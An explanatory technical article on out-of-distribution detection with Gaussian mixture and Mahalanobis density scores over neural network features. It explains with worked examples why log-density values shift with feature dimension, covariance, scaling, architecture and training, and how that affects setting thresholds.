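# Why Gaussian mixture density scores over neural features differ between datasets and feature spaces, and how to set thresholds on them

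## What is a density score over neural features, and how does it flag unfamiliar inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD if it comes from a different one. A standard test pairs two collections of small colour images: CIFAR-10, which holds ten categories of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which holds digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no category for digits, but it will still assign every digit to one of its ten categories. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a narrower definition and counts an image as OOD only if it belongs to none of the known categories. A heavily blurred photograph of a cat is OOD under the wider definition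 but not under this one, because blurring changes the image's distribution without changing its category. The wider definition suits a density score better because the score depends on the distribution.

A classifier's output probabilities may not show that an input is unfamiliar, because they only compare the categories with one another. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's last numbers into one probability per category, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Softmax entropy measures how evenly these probabilities are spread, and a high value suggests doubt. But an input unlike any category can still have low entropy if one category fits much less badly than the rest. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* that softmax gives a relative ranking and no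 absolute measure of confidence.

A density score instead uses values computed inside the network. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a chosen layer is the input's feature vector, or its features, and the length of that list, d, is the dimension of the feature space, often several hundred. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) notes that a common choice is the second-to-last layer, just before the one that outputs a category. Training inputs of the same category tend to have similar features, so they form a cluster of points in this space. The density score measures how densely the training points lie around a new input's features.

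### From features to a score

The usual model of one such cloud is the Gaussian, or bell curve. For a single feature z it requires two numbers: the mean μ, which is the average value, and the variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. The height of the curve at z is

N(z) = exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

where exp(x) stands for e raised to the power x. With d features the mean becomes a list of d averages, and a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance. This is a d-by-d table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and, everywhere else, a number for how far two features rise and fall together. The bell becomes a hill, stretched in the directions in which the training features vary most.

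A single hill describes several clouds badly. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) therefore adds up C of them, each with a weight w, and the weights sum to 1:

q(z) = w₁N₁(z) + w₂N₂(z) + … + w_C N_C(z).

Fitting a mixture to unlabelled points takes an iterative search. With labelled training data there is a short cut, Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), which gives each category one Gaussian and computes its mean and covariance directly. These are the steps that Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, set out:

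1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Run every training input through the finished network and record its features at the chosen layer.
3. For each category, compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the recorded features, and set the weight to the category's share of the training data.
4. For a new input, compute the features z and evaluate q(z).
5. Take the natural logarithm, log q(z). In hundreds of dimensions the density itself is often too small or too large for a computer to store, and the logarithm keeps the order of the values.
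6. Flag the input as OOD if the log-density falls below a threshold.

So a higher score means a more familiar input. This direction is worth checking in borrowed code, because the pseudo-code in the appendix of Mukhoti and colleagues' paper flags an input whose log-density is at or above the threshold, the reverse of their own algorithm.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a mixture small enough to work through by hand. It has one feature and two equally weighted categories, with means 2 and −2 and a variance of 1 each. For four values of the feature the formulas above give:

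| Feature z | Probability of the likelier category | Squared distance to the nearest mean | log q(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −2.92 |
| 4 | above 0.9999 | 4 | −3.61 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 64 | −33.61 |

The value z = 10 lies far outside both clouds, and the log-density there is 32 lower than at the centre of a cloud. The probability of the likelier category is nevertheless even closer to 1 than at the centre, because the other category is further away. At z = 0 the two categories are equally likely, but the input is not very unusual.

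### Counting the mistakes

A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and the names for them cause a good deal of confusion. Take ten inputs with these log-density scores:

- ID: −180, −190, −200, −215, −250
- OOD: −195, −240, −260, −300, −420

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Raising the threshold trades one for the other:

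| Threshold | ID inputs flagged (false alarms) | OOD inputs accepted (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| −255 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| −220 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| −192 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The two most common summary figures in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. In the example, the ID input scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing would give 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is −255. The detector then also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

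Most OOD papers, including Morteza and Li's, treat ID inputs as the positives when they report the false positive rate (FPR). A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector fails to flag, and FPR95 is a miss rate. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) instead labels OOD inputs as the positives, so its false positive rate is the false-alarm rate, as it would be for a medical test. On the ten inputs above, a threshold that catches every OOD input flags three of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 computed with those labels would be 60% instead of 40%. Swapping the labels doesn't change AUROC, provided that the sign of the score is also switched.

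### The Mahalanobis score

Many detectors use a simpler relative of the mixture density, the Mahalanobis score, which goes back to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Each category has its own mean, but all categories share one covariance matrix Σ. The usual reason for sharing, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* explains, is that a single category rarely has enough examples to estimate its own matrix. The score is −M, where M is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features z to the nearest category mean μ. For one feature, M is (z − μ)²/σ², the squared distance in units of the fitted spread σ. For d features, M is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), which accounts for the fitted spread in every direction.

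The logarithm of a single Gaussian shows what the Mahalanobis score leaves out:

log N(z) = −½ (M + d·log 2π + log det Σ).

The last term, the log-determinant, measures the volume that the Gaussian occupies. Under a shared covariance, this term and d·log 2π are the same for every input and category, so dropping them shifts every score by the same amount and keeps the inputs in the same order. Morteza and Li prove that, with equal weights, a detector without these constants makes the same decisions once its threshold is shifted by a fixed amount.

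When each category has its own covariance, the log-determinants differ, and Ahuja and colleagues insist on the full log-likelihood in that case. A change to the toy mixture shows why distance alone is not enough. Suppose the category at 2 keeps its variance of 1, but the category at −2 now has a variance of 9. The point z = 1 then has a squared distance, divided by variance, of 1 to both means, but the narrow category's density there is three times the wide one's.

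The other simplification is that the Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest category, while the mixture adds up all of them, so the two scores can rank inputs differently. In the toy mixture, z = 0 and z = 4 both have M = 4, but the log-density is 0.69 (log 2) higher at z = 0 because both categories contribute there. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) shows that, apart from a constant, the mixture log-density lies between −½M and −½M + log C, where C is the number of categories. The margin is therefore at most 2.3 for ten categories and 6.9 for a thousand. Because the order of two inputs can reverse when their values of −½M differ by less than this margin, the paper's conclusion that a threshold on one score is equivalent to a threshold on the other is too strong.

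On real networks, it rarely matters whether the score uses the nearest category or the sum over categories. Morteza and Li compared the two, both with a shared covariance, and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 93.24% for the nearest category and 93.23% for the sum, and FPR95 was 36.96% and 37.21%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, AUROC was 82.70% and 82.67%, and FPR95 was 57.01% and 57.03%.

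Whether the categories share a covariance matters more, at least in layers further from the output. Ahuja and colleagues tested three layers of a DenseNet image network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. At the layer furthest from the output, replacing the shared covariance with separate ones raised AUROC from 51.1%, barely better than guessing, to 78.1%. At the layer nearest the output, the shared covariance did slightly better, with 77.2% compared to 75.2%.

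You can't reliably tell from a score's name which of these scores a system computes. The robotics paper *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) fits a Gaussian mixture and reports a "GMM score", but this score is the Mahalanobis distance to the closest component. It omits the log-determinant and rises as inputs become less familiar.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The full mixture density became a common choice through Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti and colleagues. The Mahalanobis method of 2018 had added steps to its density score: it changed each test input slightly before scoring it and combined the scores of several layers in a second, trained detector. Mukhoti and colleagues note that it also used held-out OOD examples for tuning. They suspected that these additions compensated for problems in the feature space. One such problem is feature collapse, in which a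 network maps an OOD input onto the same features as a familiar one, so no density fitted afterwards can separate the two.

DDU addresses this problem during training with spectral normalisation and residual connections. Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, which helps to keep different inputs apart. Together they encourage distances in feature space to stay roughly in proportion to distances between the original images. After training, DDU fits GDA, with a separate covariance per category, to the outputs of the last convolutional layer in one pass over the training data. It needs no OOD data, and scoring an input takes one run of one network.

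DDU marks an input as OOD if its density is low. It also uses the softmax entropy to find inputs that are familiar but ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. These inputs have both high density and high entropy.

The main result used a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. Averaged over 25 training runs, the mixture density reached an AUROC of 97.86%, compared with 94.44% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. An ensemble of five networks, which takes five times as much compute to train and run, reached 97.73%. The density scored 96.08% without spectral normalisation, so it accounted for about half of the gain over softmax entropy by itself. On harder images the gain was larger, but detection was weak. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, and the deliberately difficult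 ImageNet-O as OOD data, DDU scored 59.44% and softmax entropy 50.65%.

Those figures are now dated. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared DDU with more than twenty alternatives in the benchmark included with *probly*, a software package. On CIFAR-10, DDU still beat the plain network, both on OOD images that resemble the training categories (AUROC of 89.9% against 87.2%) and on more distant ones (93.5% against 91.2%). On ImageNet, it was slightly ahead of the plain network on distant images (79.8% against 77.9%) but well behind on similar ones (68.1% against 77.7%). Ensemble-based methods did best in all four comparisons.

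### A ranking without a cut-off

AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, and FPR95 sets its threshold from each detector's own scores, so neither depends on the size of the numbers. If we add 700 to all ten scores in the earlier example, the ID inputs run from 450 to 520 and the OOD inputs from 280 to 505. AUROC is still 84% and FPR95 is still 40%, but the old threshold of −220, which caught four of the five OOD inputs, now catches none. A published AUROC of 97.86% therefore can't be used to set a threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) makes a related objection, that the usual metrics reduce the scores to a binary decision and ignore how the values are distributed, which someone choosing a threshold needs to know.

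## What sets the numerical size of a log-density?

Most of a log-density's size comes from the number of features and from how tightly the training features cluster. How familiar the particular input is makes up a much smaller part. The formula for a single Gaussian shows why:

log N(z) = −½ [d log 2π + log det Σ + M].

Only M, the squared Mahalanobis distance, depends on the input.

The term d log 2π arises because the area under a bell curve must be 1. A curve with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 has a peak height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. With d independent features of this kind, the heights multiply, so the peak density is 0.40 to the power d. Each added feature lowers the score by ½ log 2π, or 0.92 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm). With 512 features, this term contributes −470.5 nats.

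The log-determinant corrects for spreads other than 1. Every covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions in which the fitted cloud varies independently. The variances in these directions are the matrix's eigenvalues, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. Halving the cloud's width in one direction squeezes the same probability into half the space, so the density doubles and the score rises by log 2, or 0.69.

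Because the logarithms add up, narrow directions can outweigh wide ones. Suppose one cloud has a variance of 1 in each of 512 directions, and another has a variance of 1.99 in half of them and 0.01 in the other half. Both have a total variance of 512, but at any given M the second cloud's score is 501 nats higher.

### The scores of ID inputs

Assuming that ID features follow the fitted Gaussian exactly gives a baseline for the centre and spread of the scores. Real features follow it only roughly, mostly because of the network and its training.

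Take an ID input, subtract the mean from its features, turn the axes to match the cloud's own directions, and divide each coordinate by the standard deviation in that direction. The result is d independent numbers u₁, …, u_d, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and M is the sum of their squares. Such a sum has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. A single squared term u² has mean 1. Its variance is 2, because the average of u⁴ is 3 and 3 − 1² = 2. So M has mean d and variance 2d, and the score has

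mean = −½ [d log 2π + log det Σ + d],

standard deviation = ½ √(2d) = √(d/2).

The mean score is minus the Gaussian's differential entropy, which is defined as the average of −log N(z) over the distribution and measures how spread out the distribution is. Unlike softmax entropy, differential entropy can be negative, so ID inputs have a positive average score when their features are clustered tightly enough.

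The formula for the mean is simpler in terms of g, the geometric mean of the standard deviations in the d directions. The average ID score is −d log(4.13 g), where 4.13 ≈ √(2πe). This average is zero when g is about 0.242, whatever the number of features. It is negative for larger g and positive for smaller g, and for a given g its magnitude is proportional to d.

Three idealised feature spaces show how large the effect is. Spaces A and C have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and space B has 0.1.

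| | Space A | Space B | Space C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features d | 512 | 512 | 2048 |
| Standard deviation per direction | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Part from d log 2π | −470.5 | −470.5 | −1882.0 |
| Part from log det Σ | 0 | +1178.9 | 0 |
| Average part from M | −256.0 | −256.0 | −1024.0 |
| Mean ID score | −726.5 | +452.4 | −2906.0 |
| Standard deviation of ID scores | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 5% quantile of ID scores | −753.4 | +425.6 | −2959.2 |

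The last row is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. For a normal distribution, this threshold would be 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. Here it is slightly lower because the chi-square distribution has a longer tail toward large distances.

The ID inputs fit their model perfectly in all three spaces, but the average scores differ by as much as 3,358 nats between spaces. Within each space, the scores vary by only a few dozen nats. The mean depends on d and the log-determinant, while the standard deviation depends only on d, so A and B have the same standard deviation even though their means differ by 1,179 nats. The standard deviation also grows much more slowly with d than the mean does. C has four times as many features as A, and its mean score is four times as large, but its standard deviation is only twice as large.

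Feature spaces used in practice differ widely in dimension. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) lists eleven pretrained image networks with 384 to 2,560 features. If every direction had unit variance, the average in-distribution score would be about −545 in the smallest space and −3,632 in the largest.

### Why no ID input comes near the maximum

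The highest possible score in space A is −470.5, at the mean, where M is 0. The average ID input scores 256 nats lower, which is 16 standard deviations. An input can score near the maximum only if all 512 of its coordinates are near zero, but ID inputs lie in a thin shell about √d from the mean, or 22.6 in space A. A score of −727 is therefore ordinary for an ID input, even though the density is e²⁵⁶ times smaller than at the mean.

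Some researchers conclude that an unusually high score should also count as suspicious. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input lies in the typical set, the region whose log-density is close to the average. In space A, such a test would flag an input with features exactly at the mean, while a detector that flags only low scores would rate it the most familiar input possible. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a similar correction. In the notation used here, one of its scores is −(M − d)²/d, which is highest at M = d and falls on both sides.

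In a commentary on density-based detection, appliedAI TransferLab doubts that the centre is clearly unusual. A small region around the mean holds more points than a region of the same size in the shell. The shell holds nearly all the points because its total volume is so much larger. Whether the centre counts as unfamiliar depends on whether the length of the feature vector matters for the problem, which can't be determined from the density alone.

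### Why a density can exceed 1

A log-density can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can be larger than 1. A density is a probability per unit of width, and only the total area under its curve has to equal 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak of 3.99. The chance of landing in an interval of width 0.01 at the peak is about 3.99 × 0.01, or 4%.

In many dimensions these factors multiply. The peak density in space B is 3.99⁵¹², or about e⁷⁰⁸, which is close to the largest number (about e⁷¹⁰) that double precision, the usual format in scientific software, can store. The 5% quantile of the density in space A, e⁻⁷⁵³, rounds to zero. Code that computes the density and then takes its logarithm would return minus infinity for such an ID input, so the whole calculation has to use logarithms.

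A density also has units. If people's heights have a standard deviation of 0.07 metres, the peak density is 5.7 per metre. In centimetres, the standard deviation is 7 and the peak density is 0.057 per centimetre. This change of unit alone lowers the log-density at the peak from 1.74 to −2.86. A log-density over 512 features depends on the unit chosen for each feature.

### Multiplying the features by a constant

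The effect of a change of units follows from conservation of probability. Multiply every feature by a positive number a. A small cube with sides of length h becomes a cube with sides of length ah, so its volume grows by a factor of aᵈ. It still contains the same inputs and the same probability, so the density must fall by the factor aᵈ. Hence

new log-density = old log-density − d log a.

The three terms of the Gaussian give the same result. The covariance matrix becomes a²Σ and its log-determinant rises by 2d log a, so the score falls by d log a. M stays the same because the distance from the mean and the fitted spread scale together. With 2,048 features, doubling every feature lowers every score by 1,420 nats. Dividing all 512 features of space A by ten gives space B, whose scores are higher by 512 × log 10, or 1,179 nats. These shifts assume that the density was refitted to the rescaled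 features or converted by the rule above.

Every input's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. A network can therefore detect equally well with scores near −700 or near +450, and the sign does not indicate detection quality.

Even a small change of scale shifts the scores a lot. Increasing every feature by 3.2% in space A lowers all scores by one standard deviation, and an increase of 1.6% has the same effect in space C.

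Other linear changes of coordinates work in the same way. An invertible matrix A, which may rotate, stretch and mix the features, lowers every score by log |det A|. Rotation alone changes nothing. Standardisation, which subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, raises every score by the sum of the logarithms of those standard deviations. (If the standard deviations are below 1, this sum is negative and the scores fall.)

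This matters when comparing log-densities from different software. Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks*, fit their density to normalised data and then convert it back to the original scale. A program that skips the conversion reports different log-densities for the same model and data, and in space B the difference would be 1,179 nats.

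### Nonlinear changes of coordinates

A nonlinear map stretches some parts of the space more than others. The density at each point is divided by the local stretching factor, which for several features is the absolute determinant of the matrix of the map's derivatives. Density therefore rises where the map squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart, which can change the ranking of inputs by density.

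One feature is enough to show this. Let z follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and replace it with y = eᶻ. No information disappears, since log y gives z back. The local stretching factor is eᶻ, so the log-density changes by −z:

| z | Log-density of z | Stretching factor | Log-density of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.92 | 0.14 | −0.92 |
| −1 | −1.42 | 0.37 | −0.42 |
| 0 | −0.92 | 1.00 | −0.92 |
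| 1 | −1.42 | 2.72 | −2.42 |

In the original coordinate, z = 0 scores highest. In the new one, z = −1 scores higher than z = 0, and z = −2 scores the same as z = 0. A threshold of −2 would flag z = −2 and accept z = 1 in the original coordinate, and do the opposite in the new one. Both columns are exact densities, so a better fit would not remove the disagreement.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) turns this observation into a general objection to density-based anomaly detection. Earlier work had found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 images often fail to flag SVHN images as anomalous, and many researchers blamed poor density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh ask whether a perfect density model would solve the problem. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should classify an input the same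 way in any coordinates that preserve all the information about it. A perfect classifier meets this standard because changing coordinates does not change an input's category.

Density scores fail the test. Under mild conditions, an invertible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which all inputs have a density of 1 and no threshold can separate them. An invertible map can also produce any ranking of the inputs. To give each input x a desired density s(x), where s is continuous and stays above some positive number, the map stretches the last coordinate around x by the factor p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the true density. For example, where the true density is 8 and the desired density is 2, the map stretches by a factor of 4, which lowers the density to 2.

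Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't make density a reliable sign of an outlier either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that twists a small region so that two chosen points trade places, and therefore densities, while the distribution as a whole stays the same. So features can be perfectly Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance, and still give an outlier the density of an ordinary input. Le Lan and Dinh add that learned features can be manipulated in the same way, even if they contain only information relevant to the task.

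Their solution is to divide by the density of a second, background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio. But someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing where OOD inputs will lie.

### Is a trained feature space an arbitrary choice?

The usual reply is that the principle is too strict. appliedAI TransferLab reports that reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected the paper mainly for this reason, and it agrees with them. Its argument uses the same uniform distribution as Le Lan and Dinh. A detector that gives the same verdicts in all coordinates must also give them in the coordinates where the data are uniform. All problems look alike there, so the detector's outlying region must be fixed before any data are available. With one feature, that region is a fixed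 set of percentiles that always count as anomalous. A useful detector has to depend on coordinates, and choosing them is a way of stating which inputs count as similar.

On this view, a trained network's features are better coordinates than most. Training for classification moves inputs of the same category closer together, while pixel values reflect an image's colours and textures more than its content. Ding and colleagues compared pixels with features using a diffusion model, a flexible neural density estimator, instead of a Gaussian. The model gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images when it was trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, but it separated the two datasets much better when it was trained on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier.

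Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe density scoring as dependent on the space rather than flawed in itself. They prove that if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the feature space, ranking inputs by their ID density gives the best possible AUROC. This is a special case of ranking by the density ratio, since dividing by a constant OOD density doesn't change the order. Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can make a uniform distribution non-uniform. The result describes what a good feature space would look like, but doesn't establish whether a particular network provides one.

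Järve and colleagues got mixed results using a diffusion model's log-density on standardised ResNet-18 features. It reached an AUROC of 93.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With ImageNet-200, a set of 200 categories of photographs, it reached only 63.8% on distant OOD images and 52.2% on similar ones. The features can't fully explain the weaker ImageNet-200 results, because a single Gaussian without correlations, fitted to the same features, did better (77.2% and 70.9%). The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 categories. The quality of the density estimate therefore matters as well as the choice of coordinates.

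A more serious limit is that a network's features, unlike the coordinates in Le Lan and Dinh's argument, lose information that no later change of coordinates can restore. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 categories (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD inputs. Training didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

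Li and colleagues also found that the best coordinates depend on the OOD data. In networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD examples to choose those directions, and for one network, the directions that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

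So the reply is right that complete invariance is too much to demand, and there is good evidence that densities over trained features rank inputs better than densities over pixels. Le Lan and Dinh grant that people rarely design input features to mislead a density model. But their argument does show that a density is not a property of the input alone. The same photograph has a different density in every network and at every layer, and its rank among other photographs can also differ.

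### What a mixture adds

A Gaussian mixture brings in two more quantities, the weight of each category and a separate covariance for each. If the categories form well-separated clouds, only one of them contributes noticeably to the density at an input near its centre. For an input near category c,

log q(z) ≈ log w_c − ½ [d log 2π + log det Σ_c + M_c],

where w_c, Σ_c and M_c are the weight, covariance and squared distance for that category.

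The weights have little effect compared with the standard deviation of ID scores in space A, which is 16. With C equally common categories, log w_c is −log C, which is only −6.9 even for a thousand categories. The effect is smaller if the clouds overlap, because several categories then contribute to the density. If the weights are unequal, a category with 1% of the training data has a log-weight of −4.6.

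When all categories share one covariance, a score can leave out the constants if its threshold is shifted to match. Morteza and Li show that, with equal weights, a threshold λ on the density corresponds to a threshold of log(Cβλ) on the shortened score, where β is √((2π)ᵈ det Σ). In space A with ten categories, the shortened score is higher than the log-density by log 10 + 470.5, or 472.8 nats, so two programs may report average ID scores of −728.8 and −256 for the same detector.

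With a separate covariance for each category, as in DDU, the constants no longer cancel. Each category has its own offset,

b_c = log w_c − ½ (d log 2π + log det Σ_c),

and its ID inputs have an average score of b_c − d/2. The offsets can differ by far more than the scores vary within a category. Take two equally common categories with 512 features each, and let the standard deviation in every direction be 1 for the first and 1.1 for the second. The offsets then differ by 512 × log 1.1, or 48.8 nats, about three standard deviations. The tighter category has an average score of −727.2 and the wider one −776.0.

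The √(d/2) rule then describes only the spread within each category. Across both categories, the standard deviation of ID scores is 29 instead of 16, and the distribution has two peaks.

A single threshold must be about −797 to flag 5% of all ID inputs. This gives the intended overall false-alarm rate, but it flags 10% of the wider category and almost none of the tighter one, purely because the wider category's features vary by 10% more.

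The detector is too lenient for the tighter category. An OOD input near that category's cloud can have an M of 610 and still score as high as the average member of the wider category, although only about one in 500 of the tighter category's own inputs lies that far from its mean.

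## How do the network and its training change the scores?

A network's architecture fixes d, the number of features at each layer. Training determines how widely each category's features spread, which sets the log-determinant. It also determines how closely the features follow a Gaussian, which affects the squared distances M. Two networks with similar accuracy can differ in all of these. The same network saved at two points in training has the same d but can differ in the rest.

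### Architecture and layer

Within one network, d usually changes from layer to layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses the 128 features at the second stage of a ResNet-18 and the 512 at the fourth. If every direction had a variance of 1, the average ID score would be −182 at the second stage and −727 at the fourth.

The activation function, which a network applies to each value between layers, also affects the scores. The common ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced it with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01, so that differences between negative values still reach later layers. If the density uses features taken directly after the leaky ReLU, and one feature is negative for every input of a category, that feature keeps only 1% of its spread. This raises the category's log-density by log 100, or 4.6 nats. An ordinary ReLU would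 leave the feature with no spread, so the category's covariance matrix would have no inverse.

Neural features also tend to vary far more in some directions than in others. In early experiments for *Don't Collapse Your Features*, one direction accounted for 54.9% of the features' total variance. If a category's covariance had this shape in 512 dimensions, its average score would be at least 200 nats higher than if the same total variance were spread evenly. The wide direction lowers the average score by 2.8 nats, but the other 511 directions share less than half of the variance, and each raises it by about 0.4 nats.

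### Feature lengths and heavy tails

The length of a feature vector z, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared features. Classification does little to control it. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, write the output of a classifier's last layer, without its constant term, as

y = Wᵀz = ‖z‖ (Wᵀẑ),

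where W holds the layer's weights, ‖z‖ is the length and ẑ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The direction ẑ decides which category wins. The length only multiplies all the outputs, which makes the softmax more or less confident. A network can therefore classify well even if its feature lengths vary widely.

The length of a Gaussian feature vector varies much less, relative to its typical value, in many dimensions than in few. Its squared length has mean tr Σ + ‖μ‖², where the trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7, about 2% of that length.

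In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested how well real networks meet this expectation, to explain why the Mahalanobis score works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. They took their OOD images from NINCO, a dataset whose makers had removed pictures of ImageNet categories. SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 features, classified ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy but had an FPR95 of 58.2%. A Vision Transformer (ViT) trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, had a lower accuracy of 84.5% but a better FPR95 of 31.3%.

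For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. The real lengths varied far more, both within categories and between category averages. The uneven shape of the fitted covariance can't explain this difference, because the artificial features were drawn using that covariance. In the augreg ViT, the lengths varied roughly as much as expected from a Gaussian.

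They then examined three individual directions per network with quantile-quantile (QQ) plots, which compare the sorted values of a sample with those expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data fall on a straight line. The features of SwinV2-B and of DeiT3, another transformer, had much heavier tails, with more values far from the category mean than a Gaussian would produce. The features of the augreg ViT stayed close to the line. Three directions is a small sample, but the lengths, which combine all directions, show the same pattern.

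Heavy tails change the spread of the scores but not their average on the training data. If nothing has been added to the fitted covariance, the average of M over the inputs used to fit a Gaussian is exactly d, whatever the shape of the data. This is because M divides the squared deviations by the fitted covariance, which is itself the average of those squared deviations. The average training score therefore depends only on d and the log-determinant, but the rule that the standard deviation is √(d/2) no longer holds.

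That rule fails quickly in Space A from the previous section, which has 512 features of variance 1. If we multiply each input's deviation from the mean by its own random factor, whose square has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, distances from the mean vary by about 10%. M still averages 512, but the standard deviation of the score rises from 16 to 54. The threshold of −753, calculated to flag 5% of ID inputs, now flags roughly 30%.

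### Short features that look familiar

Feature length also affected the Mahalanobis score in SwinV2-B, where inputs with longer features received larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. To test this effect, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the OOD images by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector caught every OOD image. At about half the length, it accepted all of them, as it did when the constant was zero and every OOD image had the same all-zero feature vector.

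This result follows from the formula for M. At the origin, M is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ for the nearest category mean μ. SwinV2-B's training inputs have an average M of 1,024 from their own category's mean, so the threshold must allow distances of about that size. The detector accepts the origin if any category mean is closer to it than the threshold, even though no training image has features there.

Because of this gap, a detector can miss images that contain almost nothing. A plain black image, for example, produces little activity in a network, so its feature vector tends to be short. In 17 synthetic tests with such images and noise, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5 tests with ConvNeXtV2, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, a method that matches images with captions.

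Feature length alone doesn't reliably indicate that an input is OOD. Earlier work found that OOD inputs usually have shorter features than ID inputs, but Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often have longer ones.

### The same architecture with different training

Four of the networks that Müller and Hein tested share the ViT-B/16 architecture, so the differences between them come from training. The table also includes SwinV2-B for comparison. The arrows show the change when features are scaled to length 1.

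| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Variance deviation | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% |
| ViT, miil | 84.3% | 0.12 → 0.09 | 56.2% → 35.4% |
| ViT, CLIP | 86.2% | 0.17 → 0.08 | 57.2% → 35.8% |
| ViT, augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% |

The variance deviation measures how badly one shared covariance fits the separate categories. It is the squared relative difference between a category's variance and the shared variance along a given direction, averaged over directions and categories. Its square root gives the typical relative difference, which is about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg ViT.

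The most closely matched networks in the table are augreg and augreg2. Both start from the same pretrained checkpoint and differ only in the last stage of training, which used different learning rates and augmentations. The augreg2 network is slightly more accurate, but it accepts more than twice as many OOD images. Müller and Hein didn't establish which part of the training recipe causes this. Variance deviation can't fully explain it, because augreg2 has a lower value than SwinV2-B but a higher FPR95.

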